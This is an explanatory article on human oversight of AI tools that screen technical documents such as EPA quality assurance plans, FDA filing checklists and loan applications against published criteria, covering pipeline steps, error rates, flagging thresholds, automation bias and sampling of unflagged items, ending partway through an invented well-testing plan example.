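# Human oversight of AI tools that screen technical documents against published criteria

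## What these tools are and how they work

AI document screening uses software to compare a submitted document with a published list of requirements. The software relies on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary words. It searches the document for material relevant to each requirement and reports the requirements that seem unmet. Regulators, banks, auditors and scientific conferences have built or tried such tools on documents ranging from short research papers to securities prospectuses of several hundred pages. A qualified human reviewer is still responsible for the finding on the document.

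A criterion is one requirement in the published list. A flag is the tool's report that a criterion seems unmet, partly met or impossible to judge. A false flag is a flag on a criterion that the document meets. A miss is an unmet criterion that the tool does not flag.

### Three published lists

Anyone who gathers environmental data for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must first write a quality assurance project plan, which sets out who will collect what, by which methods, and how they will tell good data from bad. Work may not start until the plan is approved, except in emergencies and some police operations. The EPA's *Quality Assurance Project Plan Standard* sets the plan's minimum contents, and the EPA's *Quality Assurance Project Plan Guidance* ends with an example checklist for reviewers. Each row lists one element of the plan, with spaces for the reviewer to mark whether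 it is acceptable (yes, no or partially), give the page or section, and add comments. Most of the tools described below similarly produce a verdict, a location and a comment for each criterion.

The EPA's list has quirks that an experienced human reviewer handles without much thought but that a careless conversion into software would carry over. Several rows are marked as best practice rather than requirements, so a flag on one of them does not indicate a defect. Two rows, one on version dates and one on task schedules, appear twice, and a tool that turns every row into a question will count one gap as two. The row on each participant's responsibilities belongs to element A8 of the standard but appears among the rows for A5. The EPA offers the list only as an example, and its offices are free to write their own.

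The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale in the United States, uses its checklists at an earlier stage. Before the full review of a new drug begins, FDA staff have 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and they can refuse to file it. The October 2025 revision of the FDA's *Good Review Practice* (2025) made public the lists that staff in each discipline use for this decision. The clinical list has 41 numbered items, with spaces for yes, no, not applicable and a comment. According to the FDA, it refused to file more than 200 applications in ten years, and companies with a new molecular entity (roughly, a new active ingredient) took 426 days on average to resubmit. The FDA also says the lists are not necessarily comprehensive, so an application can pass every item and still be refused, and a tool built on the lists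 has the same limitation.

A building code is harder to screen against because it sets requirements for a structure, and the official has only documents that describe that structure. Some of its criteria are plain limits, such as a minimum width for an exit, while others depend on words like "adequate". Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, review the long effort to translate such codes into rules that a computer can run against a digital model of the building. They cite research finding that simple rules alone cannot settle a substantial share of the requirements, partly because the drafters deliberately left room for judgement and partly because the wording is loose. Permit offices that use screening tools today still face this problem.

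### Completeness and substance

A completeness check establishes that a required item is present in the document, while a substantive check establishes that the content is correct, sufficient and suited to the case. A single row of a checklist can require both. Under the EPA's *Example of a QAPP Review Checklist*, the title of a plan must contain the words "Quality Assurance Project Plan", which anyone can verify at a glance, and it must also describe the project, which takes some knowledge of the project to verify. The human reviewer also confirms that the plan has a signature block for the quality assurance manager and that it describes in detail how the planned work will satisfy the project's own quality objectives. A language model can find a passage that appears to do this, but finding it doesn't establish whether the proposed number of samples is enough for the decision at hand.

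The FDA draws a similar distinction between filing issues and review issues. A filing issue makes an application incomplete or unreviewable on its face. A review issue calls for in-depth study and complex judgement, for instance on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and staff may not refuse to file an application because of one. The agency acknowledges that many issues don't fit easily into either category and that the classification often depends on the size of the deficiency. Where a company explains why it left out a section, the agency's manual requires staff to weigh the merits of the explanation as well as confirm that there is one. A screening tool that returns "met" because it found an explanation has checked only for completeness and has not assessed whether the explanation is adequate.

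### Points of use

An applicant can run such a tool before submission and fix the problems it finds. The FDA intended this kind of self-check, without AI, when it made its lists available to drug companies. The NeurIPS Checklist Assistant offered an automated version to authors at a machine-learning conference. *CheckSupport* (2026) describes a tool that goes further and drafts the author's answers to a journal's submission checklist.

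The receiving office can also run the tool at intake, to decide whether a file is ready for a human reviewer, or the reviewer can use it during the assessment. Two financial examples are of this last kind. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) deals with documents that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, must examine before it accepts a security as collateral. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype built for Erste Bank in Austria that compares corporate loan applications with the bank's lending policy. That policy is internal, so the case falls a little outside the definition above, but the tool works the same way and the paper reports individual errors with unusual openness.

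The consequences of an error depend on when the tool is used. An author who receives a false flag loses a few minutes, but an intake office that acts on one without checking it returns a sound application.

### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how well a tool performs. Sensitivity is the share of unmet criteria it flags. Specificity is the share of met criteria it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

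For example, Roman and colleagues ran their system, CTRAG, on one company's documents, including security policies, staff policies and legal agreements, and compared its verdicts with those of professional compliance analysts. The following counts correspond to the percentages they published for the best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.

| | Criterion unmet | Criterion met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
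| Tool flags it | 64 | 25 (false flags) | 89 |
| Tool does not flag it | 11 (misses) | 83 | 94 |
| Total | 75 | 108 | 183 |

Sensitivity is 64 out of 75 (85 percent), specificity is 83 out of 108 (77 percent), and precision is 64 out of 89 (72 percent). The 25 false flags take time to check, but a human reviewer who checks the flags will discover them. The 11 misses are among the 94 criteria without a flag, about 12 percent of that group, so a reviewer who reads only the flags will never see them.

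Another weakness of precision is that it depends on the share of criteria that are unmet, which was 41 percent in this test. A tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would have much lower precision on carefully prepared documents, because they contain fewer real defects.

Papers also differ in how they name and define these measures. Most papers in computer science call sensitivity "recall", and some treat meeting the criteria, rather than failing them, as the positive result. Hamotskyi and colleagues, for example, report a precision of up to 91 percent, but they count an eligible security as a positive result. At best, then, about nine in ten of the securities that the system accepted were eligible. The figure doesn't measure how many of its rejections were right.

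CTRAG's results come from a single organisation and from GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have long surpassed. The percentages are consistent with a test on 183 controls (the auditors' word for criteria), although the collection holds 240. Roman and colleagues did not measure how often the analysts agreed with one another and ran no significance tests, so small differences between configurations mean little. They also report that a deployment at one of the Big Four accounting firms cut manual reviewer effort by about 60 percent, but they do not explain how the reduction was measured. PwC, one of the four, helped fund the research centre behind the work. The table is useful for showing what the measures mean, but it is a poor guide to what a tool bought today would achieve.

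### From the file to the report

CTRAG is built for auditors who check a company's documents against regulatory controls. *DocuEval* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a broader tool from the Australian research agency CSIRO. An organisation can upload its own criteria, reference standards and examples, and assemble a reviewing procedure from them. The two tools share most of their steps, and other tools follow roughly the same order.

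#### Turning the list into questions

Somebody has to decide what the tool will look for. In CTRAG, the auditors' controls were already written as questions, each with guidance on where to search and how to judge. Erste Bank, by contrast, had 90 paragraphs of policy prose, and Voboril used a language model to select only those that put a concrete requirement on the content of a loan application. Five runs each produced 34 to 36 rules. Of the 37 distinct rules, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical.

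That is fairly stable, but a requirement that drops out at this stage will never produce a flag, and the final report will show no gap. One of Voboril's filters carries this risk. The model discards a paragraph if it finds no matching information in the sample applications, which makes sense for rules about internal approvals. But if account managers habitually ignore a requirement, the samples won't contain matching information for it either, and the filter could remove it. The remedy is to have an expert read the extracted rules before anyone uses them, which the two-stage design allows.

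#### Extracting the text

A PDF mostly records where to put characters on a page. Software has to reconstruct sentences, headings and tables from that, and often converts the result into Markdown, a plain-text format that marks structure with simple symbols. DocuEval uses optical character recognition at this stage and also extracts tables and figures.

Conversion often damages tables. The EPA's guidance supplies model tables for its plans, including one that lists sampling locations alongside containers, preservation methods and maximum holding times. If the converter loses the column boundaries, a holding time may end up next to the wrong substance, or the numbers may run together in a string that nobody could interpret. The tool then wrongly flags a plan that is in order, or accepts a value that the plan does not contain. A converter that strips headers and footers as clutter also removes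 the only evidence for four rows of the EPA's checklist, which concern the version, date, title and page number on every page. Drawings and figures lose information in other ways, which need separate treatment.

Badly extracted text can also cause errors in the model's output. The Bundesbank prospectuses came with older extracted text full of odd spacing and non-standard characters, many of them left over from checkboxes. Hamotskyi and colleagues found that this led to repetitive output and broken data structures, especially on longer documents. Either cleaning the text or using a better converter fixed the problem. Such faults are visible, unlike errors in a table that was extracted incorrectly but still looks tidy.

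#### Splitting the document

Many systems next split the text into pieces, usually called chunks, because models could once process only a few pages at a time and long inputs cost more. DocuEval splits the document by section. Roman and colleagues compared fixed-length chunks of 200, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 characters with a method that groups sentences by their logical connection.

The shortest chunks failed because a requirement and the sentence that meets it rarely fit into 200 characters. With chunks this small, the system found usable evidence for only about 22 percent of the controls, when the true share was about 80 percent. The results for longer chunks are less clear. Larger chunks generally helped when the models worked from plain instructions, but once the prompt included worked examples of how analysts decide, 800 characters gave the best results with every model tested. The best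 length depended on the rest of the set-up, so an office that changes its model or prompt has reason to test the length again.

#### Finding the passages for each criterion

The system now has to find the chunks relevant to a given criterion. It usually converts every chunk, and the criterion itself, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then selects the chunks whose numbers are closest to the criterion's. Retrieval-augmented generation combines such a search with a language model, which receives only the selected text. In CTRAG's final form, that was four chunks of 800 characters, perhaps 500 words in all. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), which applies a reporting checklist to research articles, allows up to about 10,500 words per item. *CheckSupport* instead reads the manuscript in windows of 5,000 characters and moves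 on to later windows if the first extraction is too short. A long but mediocre passage near the beginning can therefore end the search before the tool reaches the right one.

If the search misses the relevant passage, even a perfect model will report that the document contains no evidence. This is especially likely when a document meets a requirement in an unexpected place. The EPA does not require a plan to follow the order of its standard, and it accepts elements that the plan only cites from another document, provided that the reference is well documented and available to the people who need it. A tool that has only the plan cannot follow the citation. Voboril had the same problem at the bank, where 25 of her 396 checks ended in "missing information", mainly because the policy or the application referred to documents the system could not access. The EPA suggests that authors who use an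 unusual layout add a table showing where each element is. The table is meant to help human reviewers, but it would help a tool at least as much.

Tools can skip the search if their models accept longer inputs. The Bundesbank system put entire prospectuses into the prompt, and Erste Bank's prototype gives the model the whole loan application for every rule. This removes one source of misses, but not all. One of the two known exceptions that Voboril's system failed to report concerned covenants, the conditions that a lender imposes on a borrower. The new loan had none, but a passage near the end of the application listed covenants from an earlier loan. Although the model had this passage in its input, it could not determine which loan the covenants belonged to.

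#### Putting the question

In most designs, the model then answers one question per criterion. Zhang and colleagues do this because each assessment then needs less text. *CheckSupport* also assesses each item separately, so that an error in one answer does not spread to the next and a human reviewer can trace each answer. But no single question covers the whole document. If page 4 gives one sample size and page 30 another, the model may find a satisfactory answer to each of two questions and miss the discrepancy. The same defect can also turn up under several related criteria, as Voboril observed, so the number of flags can overstate the number of problems.

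The range of permitted answers matters because a tool limited to yes or no, such as the appraisal tool for research articles, cannot distinguish "the article omits this" from "the search did not find it". Voboril's prototype has five verdicts: compliant, non-compliant, policy exception (a deviation that the bank allows if the application declares it), missing information, and manual review required. Across 11 loan applications, 290 of the 396 checks came back as compliant. The other 106 average almost ten per application. Voboril reports that some of these were wrong, but she and an expert examined only a selection, so the rate of false flags is unknown. The prototype reported 11 of the 13 exceptions that the bank already knew about.

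CTRAG originally used three verdicts, but its final version uses two. Roman and colleagues noticed that many of the unmet controls had been labelled "no evidence", so they counted every such answer as non-compliant, reasoning that a compliant company would normally have documented the point. This is defensible for an audit, but it changes what a flag means. Based on the published percentages, 58 of the 89 flags in the table above began as "no evidence", and 31 began as findings that the company fell short. A human reviewer has to search the documents when there is no evidence and judge a passage when there is a finding, but a report that merges the two omits the system's record of which is which.

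The model can also have the right passage but apply the wrong standard. Some companies in CTRAG's field meet a control through a supplier, such as a cloud provider that holds the necessary certification. The analysts counted this as compliant, but the models did so only when the prompt included examples of such cases. GPT-4 recognised at most 23 percent of the controls in the non-compliant class with 800-character chunks and no examples, and 55 percent with examples. The analysts' working rule was not in the published control, so a tool given only the published text will keep getting such cases wrong. Voboril's second unreported exception is a milder version of this. The model detected the exception, recognised that the application already declared it, and marked the rule as compliant, which is correct on one reading of the question.

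#### Returning a quotation and its location

A verdict alone is of little use to someone who has to sign the decision. Better designs also return a quotation and its location in the document, which correspond to the page column of the EPA's form. The Bundesbank system stores each value both in a standard format and exactly as it appears in the text, along with a quotation that includes the surrounding words. DocuEval links every point of its evaluation to a passage.

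Language models sometimes invent quotations or alter real ones so that they no longer match the source. Ordinary software can catch much of this. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) deals with court rulings, but the procedure it describes would also work well for checklists. The program reduces both the cited reference and the source text to lower-case letters and digits, without spaces or punctuation, and then checks whether the source contains the reference. A match proves that the words are there. Free-text explanations are much harder to verify because that would require a second language model, which can also make things up.

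A quotation can match the document and still not support the tool's verdict. The old covenants in the loan application, for example, would have made a genuine quotation. Hamotskyi and colleagues note that a system in their evaluation can reach the correct verdict from the wrong passage, such as one about a different amount of money that is also fixed. When a tool reports that something is missing, it has no passage to quote and can at most record where it searched, so human reviewers get the weakest evidence for these flags.

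#### Compiling the report

The last step combines the verdicts on individual criteria, and a poor method can still produce a wrong result. DocuEval can combine the scores into a simple or weighted average. This is reasonable for a research paper, where novelty may offset a clumsy presentation, but not for a list of legal requirements, where a high average can hide a single missing signature that makes the document invalid. The Bundesbank system avoids this problem by accepting a security only if the document meets all six criteria.

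In DocuEval's final step, human reviewers must complete their own assessment before they can see the model's. The screen then shows the two side by side, with reasons and excerpts for each criterion. This order is meant to keep reviewers from relying on the model. Whether this works in DocuEval is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues measured neither the tool's accuracy nor its effect on reviewers. Their only evaluation was a simulated review of one research paper under a software engineering conference's criteria, which shows that the tool's components work together.

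### Where fixed rules do better

Some criteria can be checked without a language model. A program can check whether an EPA plan claims to be valid for more than five years by subtracting one date from another, and whether the title contains four given words by searching the text. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, takes almost no computing power, and can be read by anyone who doubts it. With a language model, the same prompt may produce different outputs, which Zhang and colleagues list among the difficulties of the field. Voboril's runs agreed on 89 percent of the extracted rules, which is respectable for interpreting policy prose but would be alarmingly low for checking dates.

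The Bundesbank system splits the work between a language model and ordinary program code. The model first finds the relevant wording in the prospectus, such as "up to 10.000,00€", and puts it into a standard form. In a second pass, it judges whether the amount is fixed, as the eligibility criteria require. The code then combines the model's findings with the master data on the security, follows a decision tree for the two most complicated criteria, and works out the final result. If the result is wrong, someone can look up which stage caused the error.

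The same study suggests that simple criteria may not need the most general technology. An older system trained specifically on annotated prospectuses did best on currency, principal amount and type of instrument. The two language models did better on the terms of redemption and the two complicated criteria, and their accuracy on the document as a whole was 82 and 84 percent, against 60 for the older system. The older system also learned from examples, so this was not a direct comparison between rules and language models. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may have closed the gap on the simple criteria.

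Fixed rules don't check their input, which is easy to overlook. A rule that compares dates returns a wrong answer with no warning if a date was extracted badly. Rules also can't judge whether something is "adequate". It is often best to split a criterion into parts. For example, one item on the FDA's clinical checklist concerns whether enough patients have taken a drug meant for long-term use. The international guideline behind it recommends 1,500 patients overall, 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year, counting only those who took a dose believed to be effective. A language model can find the table of patient numbers, and a fixed rule can compare the numbers with the thresholds. The comparison is meaningful only once the clinical reviewer has decided which dose the evidence supports.

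## How flags are sorted and acted on

A finished screening report lists the criteria that a document seems to fail, and the office has to decide what to do about each one. Many tools make this unnecessarily hard by reducing every finding to a single colour or score, such as the three-level score of the NeurIPS Checklist Assistant. A red mark on a project plan could mean that a required item is missing, that its absence would be dangerous, or that the model's confidence in its answer is very high. A possible conflict of interest in the quality assurance team, which is uncertain but serious, deserves much more of a human reviewer's time than a missing list of abbreviations, which is certain but harmless.

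### Verdict, seriousness and confidence

The verdict is the tool's judgment of whether the document meets the criterion. Five values are enough for most lists of criteria: met, partly met, missing, not applicable and cannot be judged. Seriousness is the harm that would follow if the criterion were unmet and nobody noticed. Confidence is the probability that the tool's verdict is right.

Software testers have recorded some of these outcomes separately for years. *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, from the web standards consortium W3C, defines five test outcomes: passed, failed, cannot tell, inapplicable and untested. Another field records whether software, a person or both carried out the test. W3C published it as a note rather than a full standard because too few programs had adopted it.

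Marking criteria as "untested" matters because if a tool crashes on page 80, the criteria it never reached carry no flag, and a carelessly designed report will show them as met. SARIF is a format for the results of tools that look for faults in program code. Under draft rules from OASIS, the standards body that created the format, software that reads a SARIF report must not treat the results of a failed run as complete.

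SARIF also keeps verdict and seriousness in separate fields, according to the copy of its definition on Hugging Face. The levels of seriousness are error, warning and note, and they apply only where the verdict is a failure, according to the package documentation on pkg.go.dev (2021). Another possible verdict is "review". In OASIS's *Change draft for #317* (2019), a committee member explains that a tool gives this verdict to request that users look for themselves, because it isn't sophisticated enough to detect violations of the rule. The member's example is an accessibility checker that can't determine whether a page relies on colour alone to highlight important information.

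These schemes need a few adjustments for documents. "Partly met" is necessary because one criterion often has several parts, and the flag should name the missing part. "Not applicable" needs more care than in software. Many rows of the EPA checklist apply only to field work, laboratory work or existing data, so a tool that misjudges the type of project will wrongly drop several rows at once. If an element in the part on carrying out the work does not apply, the EPA also requires the plan to say so and either explain why in detail or refer to project requirements from the sponsoring office. A tool's own conclusion that the element is irrelevant doesn't satisfy that requirement.

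The seriousness of each criterion depends mostly on how people will use the document, so the office can set it in advance. Three levels are practical: serious, minor and advisory. Advisory is for best practices that the list recommends but does not require. A human reviewer can still change the level for a particular defect. The office should keep the level even where the verdict is "met", which SARIF does not do, because a missed defect on a serious criterion is the error the office most needs to find.

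Confidence is the hardest of the three to measure. A developer can ask the model for a probability, or repeat the same question and count how often the answers agree. Repetition can reveal random errors but not errors that occur in every run. If the model never received an appendix, for example, every run will flag its contents as missing. A fluent explanation is no better a guide. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model generates both its recommendation and its reasons as probable text, so they treat the reasons as plausible narratives, not as insight into how the model reached its answer.

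### Choosing an action

When the three properties are kept separate, an office can assign an action to each combination. The scheme below is an example that an office would adapt to its own work. "Sure" and "unsure" refer to the tool's confidence in its verdict.

| Verdict | Seriousness if unmet | Tool is sure | Tool is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Serious | Note only, with heavy sampling | Check by hand |
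| Met | Minor | Note only, with light sampling | Note only, with light sampling |
| Partly met | Serious | Send to a specialist | Check by hand |
| Partly met | Minor | Ask a question | Note only |
| Missing | Serious | Return to the applicant | Check by hand |
| Missing | Minor | Ask a question | Note only |
| Not applicable | Serious | Check by hand | Check by hand |
| Not applicable | Minor | Note only | Ask a question |
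| Cannot be judged | Serious | Send to a specialist | Check by hand |
| Cannot be judged | Minor | Ask a question | Note only |
| Any | Advisory | Note only | Note only |

The tool can propose "return to the applicant", but a human reviewer confirms the finding and makes the decision before anything is sent. Questions for the applicant can wait until the reviewer has finished, so that they go out in one letter instead of several.

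In the "cannot be judged" rows, confidence refers to the tool's reason for not judging the item. If the tool finds a reference to a calculation it isn't able to assess, that is a good reason to send the item to a specialist. If it finds nothing legible, the file may have converted badly, and a human reviewer should open the original before involving anyone else.

A person always checks a "not applicable" verdict on a serious criterion, even when the tool's confidence is high, because the verdict removes that criterion from the review and the check usually takes only a minute. The scheme leaves some possible defects unchecked. When the tool has low confidence about whether a minor item is missing, the effort of searching for it may outweigh the harm from the defect.

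### How many flags are wrong

Suppose an office runs 1,000 checks, each comparing one document with one criterion. The criterion is unmet in 5 percent of the checks, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent.

| | Criterion unmet | Criterion met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 45 | 95 (false flags) | 140 |
| Tool does not flag it | 5 (misses) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

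The tool is right in 900 of the 1,000 checks, but only 45 of its 140 flags are correct, a precision of 32 percent. This is because met criteria outnumber unmet ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate on met criteria produces more flags than a high success rate on unmet ones. If only 1 percent of the criteria were unmet, the same tool would give 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, a precision of 8 percent.

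Staff who see two false flags for every correct one may conclude that the tool is poor and stop reading carefully. It is only fair to tell them to expect this ratio. In this example, a flagged item has a 32 percent chance of being unmet, compared with less than 1 percent for an unflagged item, so the flags still direct attention to the items more likely to be unmet.

For an applicant, the relevant number is the chance that a sound document gets through without a flag. If a document meets all 15 criteria on a list, the tool has a specificity of 95 percent on each, and errors are independent, the chance of no false flag is 0.95 to the 15th power, or 46 percent. That means 54 percent of sound documents get at least one false flag. With 41 criteria, the number of items on the FDA's clinical checklist, the share rises to 88 percent. To keep it to 5 percent on a list of 15, the tool would need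 a specificity of about 99.7 percent on each criterion.

Errors are rarely independent. A badly converted table can cause four false flags in one document and none in the next. When errors cluster like this, fewer sound documents get a false flag, but those that do get more of them. The average remains three false flags for every four sound documents. The 54 percent is therefore probably too high, though only extreme clustering would bring it down to the 5 percent that the specificity of a single check might suggest.

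### When a flag is worth raising

Most tools have an adjustable threshold for flagging. A lower threshold catches more defects but produces more false flags, so the right setting depends on how serious a missed defect is compared with a false flag.

Let p be the probability that a criterion is unmet, C_f the cost of a needless check and C_m the cost of a miss. If the tool flags the item, the office wastes C_f whenever the criterion turns out to be met, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C_f. If the tool stays silent, the office loses C_m whenever the criterion is unmet, so the expected loss is p × C_m. Flagging is the better choice when

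p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

which rearranges to

**p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)**

Suppose a needless check takes 15 minutes and missing a defect in the sampling method leads to 16 hours (960 minutes) of repeated field work. The tool should flag the sampling method when the probability of a defect is above 15 / (15 + 960), or about 1.5 percent, so even a 2 percent chance is enough. If a missing entry in the table of contents would waste only five minutes of someone's time later, the threshold is 15 / (15 + 5), or 75 percent. Using one threshold for both criteria would produce either far too many flags on the table of contents or far too few on the sampling method.

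Low precision alone is a poor reason to reject a tool, because its value also depends on how much time each correct flag saves. In the example of 1,000 checks, the 95 false flags take about 24 hours. If each of the 45 correct flags saves 16 hours, they save 720 hours in total, and the tool is well worth using. If each saves five minutes, they save less than four hours, and the office would do better without the tool.

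An office that wants to change the threshold should look at the additional flags rather than the average. Suppose a more cautious setting raises sensitivity to 96 percent but lowers specificity to 80 percent. The tool then finds 48 of the 50 defects and produces 190 false flags. Only three of the extra 98 flags are real defects, a precision of 3 percent, which is low but still twice the break-even threshold of 1.5 percent. The three defects save 48 hours, and the 95 extra false flags take up 24.

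The formula assumes that a human reviewer who checks a flag reaches the right answer, and that the time for each check does not depend on the number of flags. A reviewer with 238 flags may well check each one less carefully than a reviewer with 140, which would reduce the benefit of the cautious setting. The tool's probabilities must also be reliable, so that about one in ten of the items it gives a 10 percent chance of being unmet is unmet. An office can test this by grouping items from closed cases by the tool's original probability and counting how many in each group were unmet, provided that the cases include some items the tool did not flag.

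### MIT Solve's three routes

MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for ventures with a social purpose, has used a screening tool on real applications to its Global Challenges. The tool gave each application a "passing probability", the estimated chance that it would advance to the next round under the screening criteria, and then sorted the applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, a staff member decided only the "To Review" applications. The routing problem is much the same in a permit office, although the competition's criteria include judgements of fit that a list of technical requirements would avoid.

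Automatic screening is appealing because of the volume of applications. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports more than 2,900 applications in 2025 and gives the time for fully manual screening as over 190 hours, or roughly four minutes each. The tool halved screening time. Wagh and Hanna's *The Future of Grant-Making* describes earlier tests in which people still decided on every application, with AI advice, and found that individual reviews were not significantly faster. The time saved in 2025 therefore probably came from applications that nobody read at this stage, so the accuracy of the automatic decisions matters a great deal.

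Staff audited 80 of those automatic decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed. In the other two, the tool had failed an application that staff passed. On a second look, the reviewers decided the tool had been right about one of these and wrong about the other, though they thought the wrongly failed application would not have reached the semifinals anyway.

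If the sample of 80 was random, an agreement rate of 88 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 79 to 93 percent. MIT Solve doesn't report how many of the 80 were passes and how many were fails, so readers can't calculate an error rate for each. A single wrong rejection, for example, would be reassuring among 60 automatic fails but not among ten.

MIT Solve calls wrong passes the safer kind of error, which is reasonable for a competition. According to MIT Solve's *Solver Program*, expert reviewers score the applications that pass screening, and judges then score the semifinalists and interview the finalists. These later stages can still eliminate a weak application, but they can't recover a good one that was rejected at screening. The situation is reversed for an office whose screening is the last check before approval, because no later stage would catch a wrong pass.

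Such an office could set its two cutoffs by slightly extending the threshold formula. Suppose a human review takes four minutes and always gives the right answer, a wrong fail wastes 200 minutes, and a wrong pass wastes 20 minutes of a later reviewer's time. An automatic fail is worthwhile only if the chance that the application deserves to pass is below 4/200, or 2 percent. An automatic pass is worthwhile if the chance that it deserves to fail is below 4/20, or 20 percent. A person reviews the rest. These figures are invented, but they show why an organisation that fears wrong rejections will send many weak applications to its staff.

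At MIT Solve, staff rejected most of the "To Review" applications, from 59 percent in the economic prosperity category to 73 percent in health. Only 3 percent of the group reached the semifinals, and under 1 percent became finalists or winners. MIT Solve concludes that it could move the cutoffs to save staff some work. This has some support, because the applications that staff advanced from this group had higher passing probabilities on average than those they failed. But staff still advanced 27 to 41 percent of the group. If success means reaching the semifinals, automatically failing more of these applications would exclude few successful ones. A permit office could not use this reasoning, because every complete application is entitled to a review, even a mediocre one.

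The audit also compared reasons. When the tool and the staff both failed an application, the staff found at least one of the tool's selected failure reasons incorrect 53 percent of the time. The most common errors concerned how well the idea fitted the challenge and how the applicant used technology. Of the tool's written explanations, 63 percent were clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but MIT Solve decided that it was not ready to send them. A correct overall decision can rest on an incorrect finding about a single criterion. A competition can tolerate such errors if it uses the reasons only internally, but a permit applicant who is given the wrong reason for a returned application may correct the wrong part of it.

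In an earlier field experiment, Lane and colleagues studied how people respond to such recommendations, using 48 applications to MIT Solve's 2024 health challenge. The 72 experts and 156 community screeners worked with no AI advice, a recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation and a written reason. Those with advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an application. A written reason made no significant difference on objective criteria, but on subjective ones it made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the advice.

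Many of these judgements have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the additional rejections were mistakes. It does give offices a reason to be careful about showing a persuasive explanation beside a verdict that depends on judgement. Screeners who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail on objective grounds were more likely to reject that recommendation. The clicks may reflect closer scrutiny, or people who already disagreed may have looked for support. Wagh and Hanna report that experienced reviewers used the advice more selectively, but Lane and colleagues found similar effects among experts and non-experts, so experience alone may not be enough protection. GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer ones write explanations at least as fluently.

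### Automatic rejection and automatic clearance

An office can automate by returning every document that has a flag or by approving every document that has none. Both save time, but they differ in who is harmed by their errors and who is likely to notice them.

Automatic rejection harms applicants whose documents are sound. With 15 criteria and a specificity of 95 percent for each, it would send back up to 54 percent of sound documents. The delay can be long if the applicant has to wait for another round or repeat a formal submission, as the FDA's refusals to file show. But applicants know they have been rejected, so they can point to the page that the tool overlooked, and their complaints give the office evidence of the tool's errors. This works only if the office states the exact criterion and applicants have the time and confidence to object, and a small charity may withdraw instead.

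Automatically clearing a defective document harms whoever relies on it later. The applicant has no reason to complain about an approval and may not know about the defect. If a plan omits a necessary control on its water samples, the first sign may be unusable results a year later. Often no one will trace the problem back to the screening tool.

A human reviewer who looks only at flags does not remove this risk. If a document fails one of 15 criteria and the tool has 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, the tool will miss the defect 10 percent of the time. In about half of those cases, it will also falsely flag at least one other criterion. The reviewer checks the flagged criteria, correctly finds that the document meets them, and approves it. The record will show a careful human review and a corrected tool error, even though the document still has the defect.

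Checking only the flags also distorts what the office learns about the tool. Each closed flag shows whether the tool was right to raise it, so the office can easily calculate precision. It can't calculate sensitivity, because it has no count of the misses. If the office adjusts the tool to reduce false flags, its figures will improve even if the number of misses doubles.

### Sampling the unflagged items

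The remedy is to have human reviewers check some of the items that the tool did not flag. This takes more work than one might hope. In the example of 1,000 checks, there are 5 misses among 860 unflagged items. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

(760/860) × (759/859) × (758/858) × (757/857) × (756/856) = 0.54

so the sample finds at least one miss only 46 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, reviewers would need to check 387 items, or 45 percent of everything the tool left alone.

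One clean sample of 100 can't reliably distinguish a tool that finds nine in ten defects from one that finds two in three. If the 860 items contained 23 misses instead of 5, the tool's 45 correct flags would give it a sensitivity of only 66 percent. A sample of 100 would still contain none of those misses more than 5 percent of the time.

Repeated samples are much more informative. If the office checks 100 unflagged items in each of ten such batches, it can expect to find about six misses among the 1,000 items. Across all 8,600 unflagged items, that rate suggests around 50 misses against 450 correct flags, or a sensitivity of about 90 percent. Because six is still a small number, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 80 and 96 percent, but the estimate is precise enough for the office to notice a serious decline after a change of model or prompt.

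The sampling rate can vary by criterion. An office can check every unflagged item on a few serious criteria and only one in fifty on minor ones, as long as it calculates the miss rate for each group separately before combining them. As in DocuEval, the reviewer should reach a conclusion before seeing the tool's verdict. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's flags, or the absence of flags, without sufficient checking.

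### A project plan with five flags

In an invented example, a county health department wants to use a federal grant to test private wells for nitrate. It submits a plan for 40 wells, and the screening tool compares the plan with criteria from the EPA checklist. The tool's report has five flags.

The first flag concerns a plan that is listed as valid for six years, which a fixed rule has checked against the five-year limit. The verdict is "partly met", the defect is minor and the tool's confidence is high, so the scheme suggests a question to the applicant. Before writing it, the human reviewer rereads the criterion, which also says that a plan can't outlast the grant agreement that funds it. The grant ends in two and a half years, so she asks the department to use that date, because a five-year plan would still fail the criterion.

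In the second flag, the tool reports that the plan gives no maximum holding time, the period within which the laboratory must analyse a water sample. It rates this as missing and serious, with high confidence. The proposed action is to return the plan. The reviewer reads the section and finds a reference to the laboratory's procedures in Appendix C, which is enough because the criterion allows a plan to "describe or reference" holding times. She opens the appendix, finds a limit of 48 hours for nitrate and confirms that it agrees with the analytical method. The flag is false, so she overrides it.

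The third flag is about the quality assurance manager, who must be independent of the work. The plan names an R. Ortiz in this role, and the field schedule lists "Ortiz" as leader of the sampling team. The tool cannot determine whether this is one person or two, so the proposed action under the scheme is a check by hand. The reviewer finds only one Ortiz on the organisation chart and changes the action to a return. The department will have to appoint someone else.

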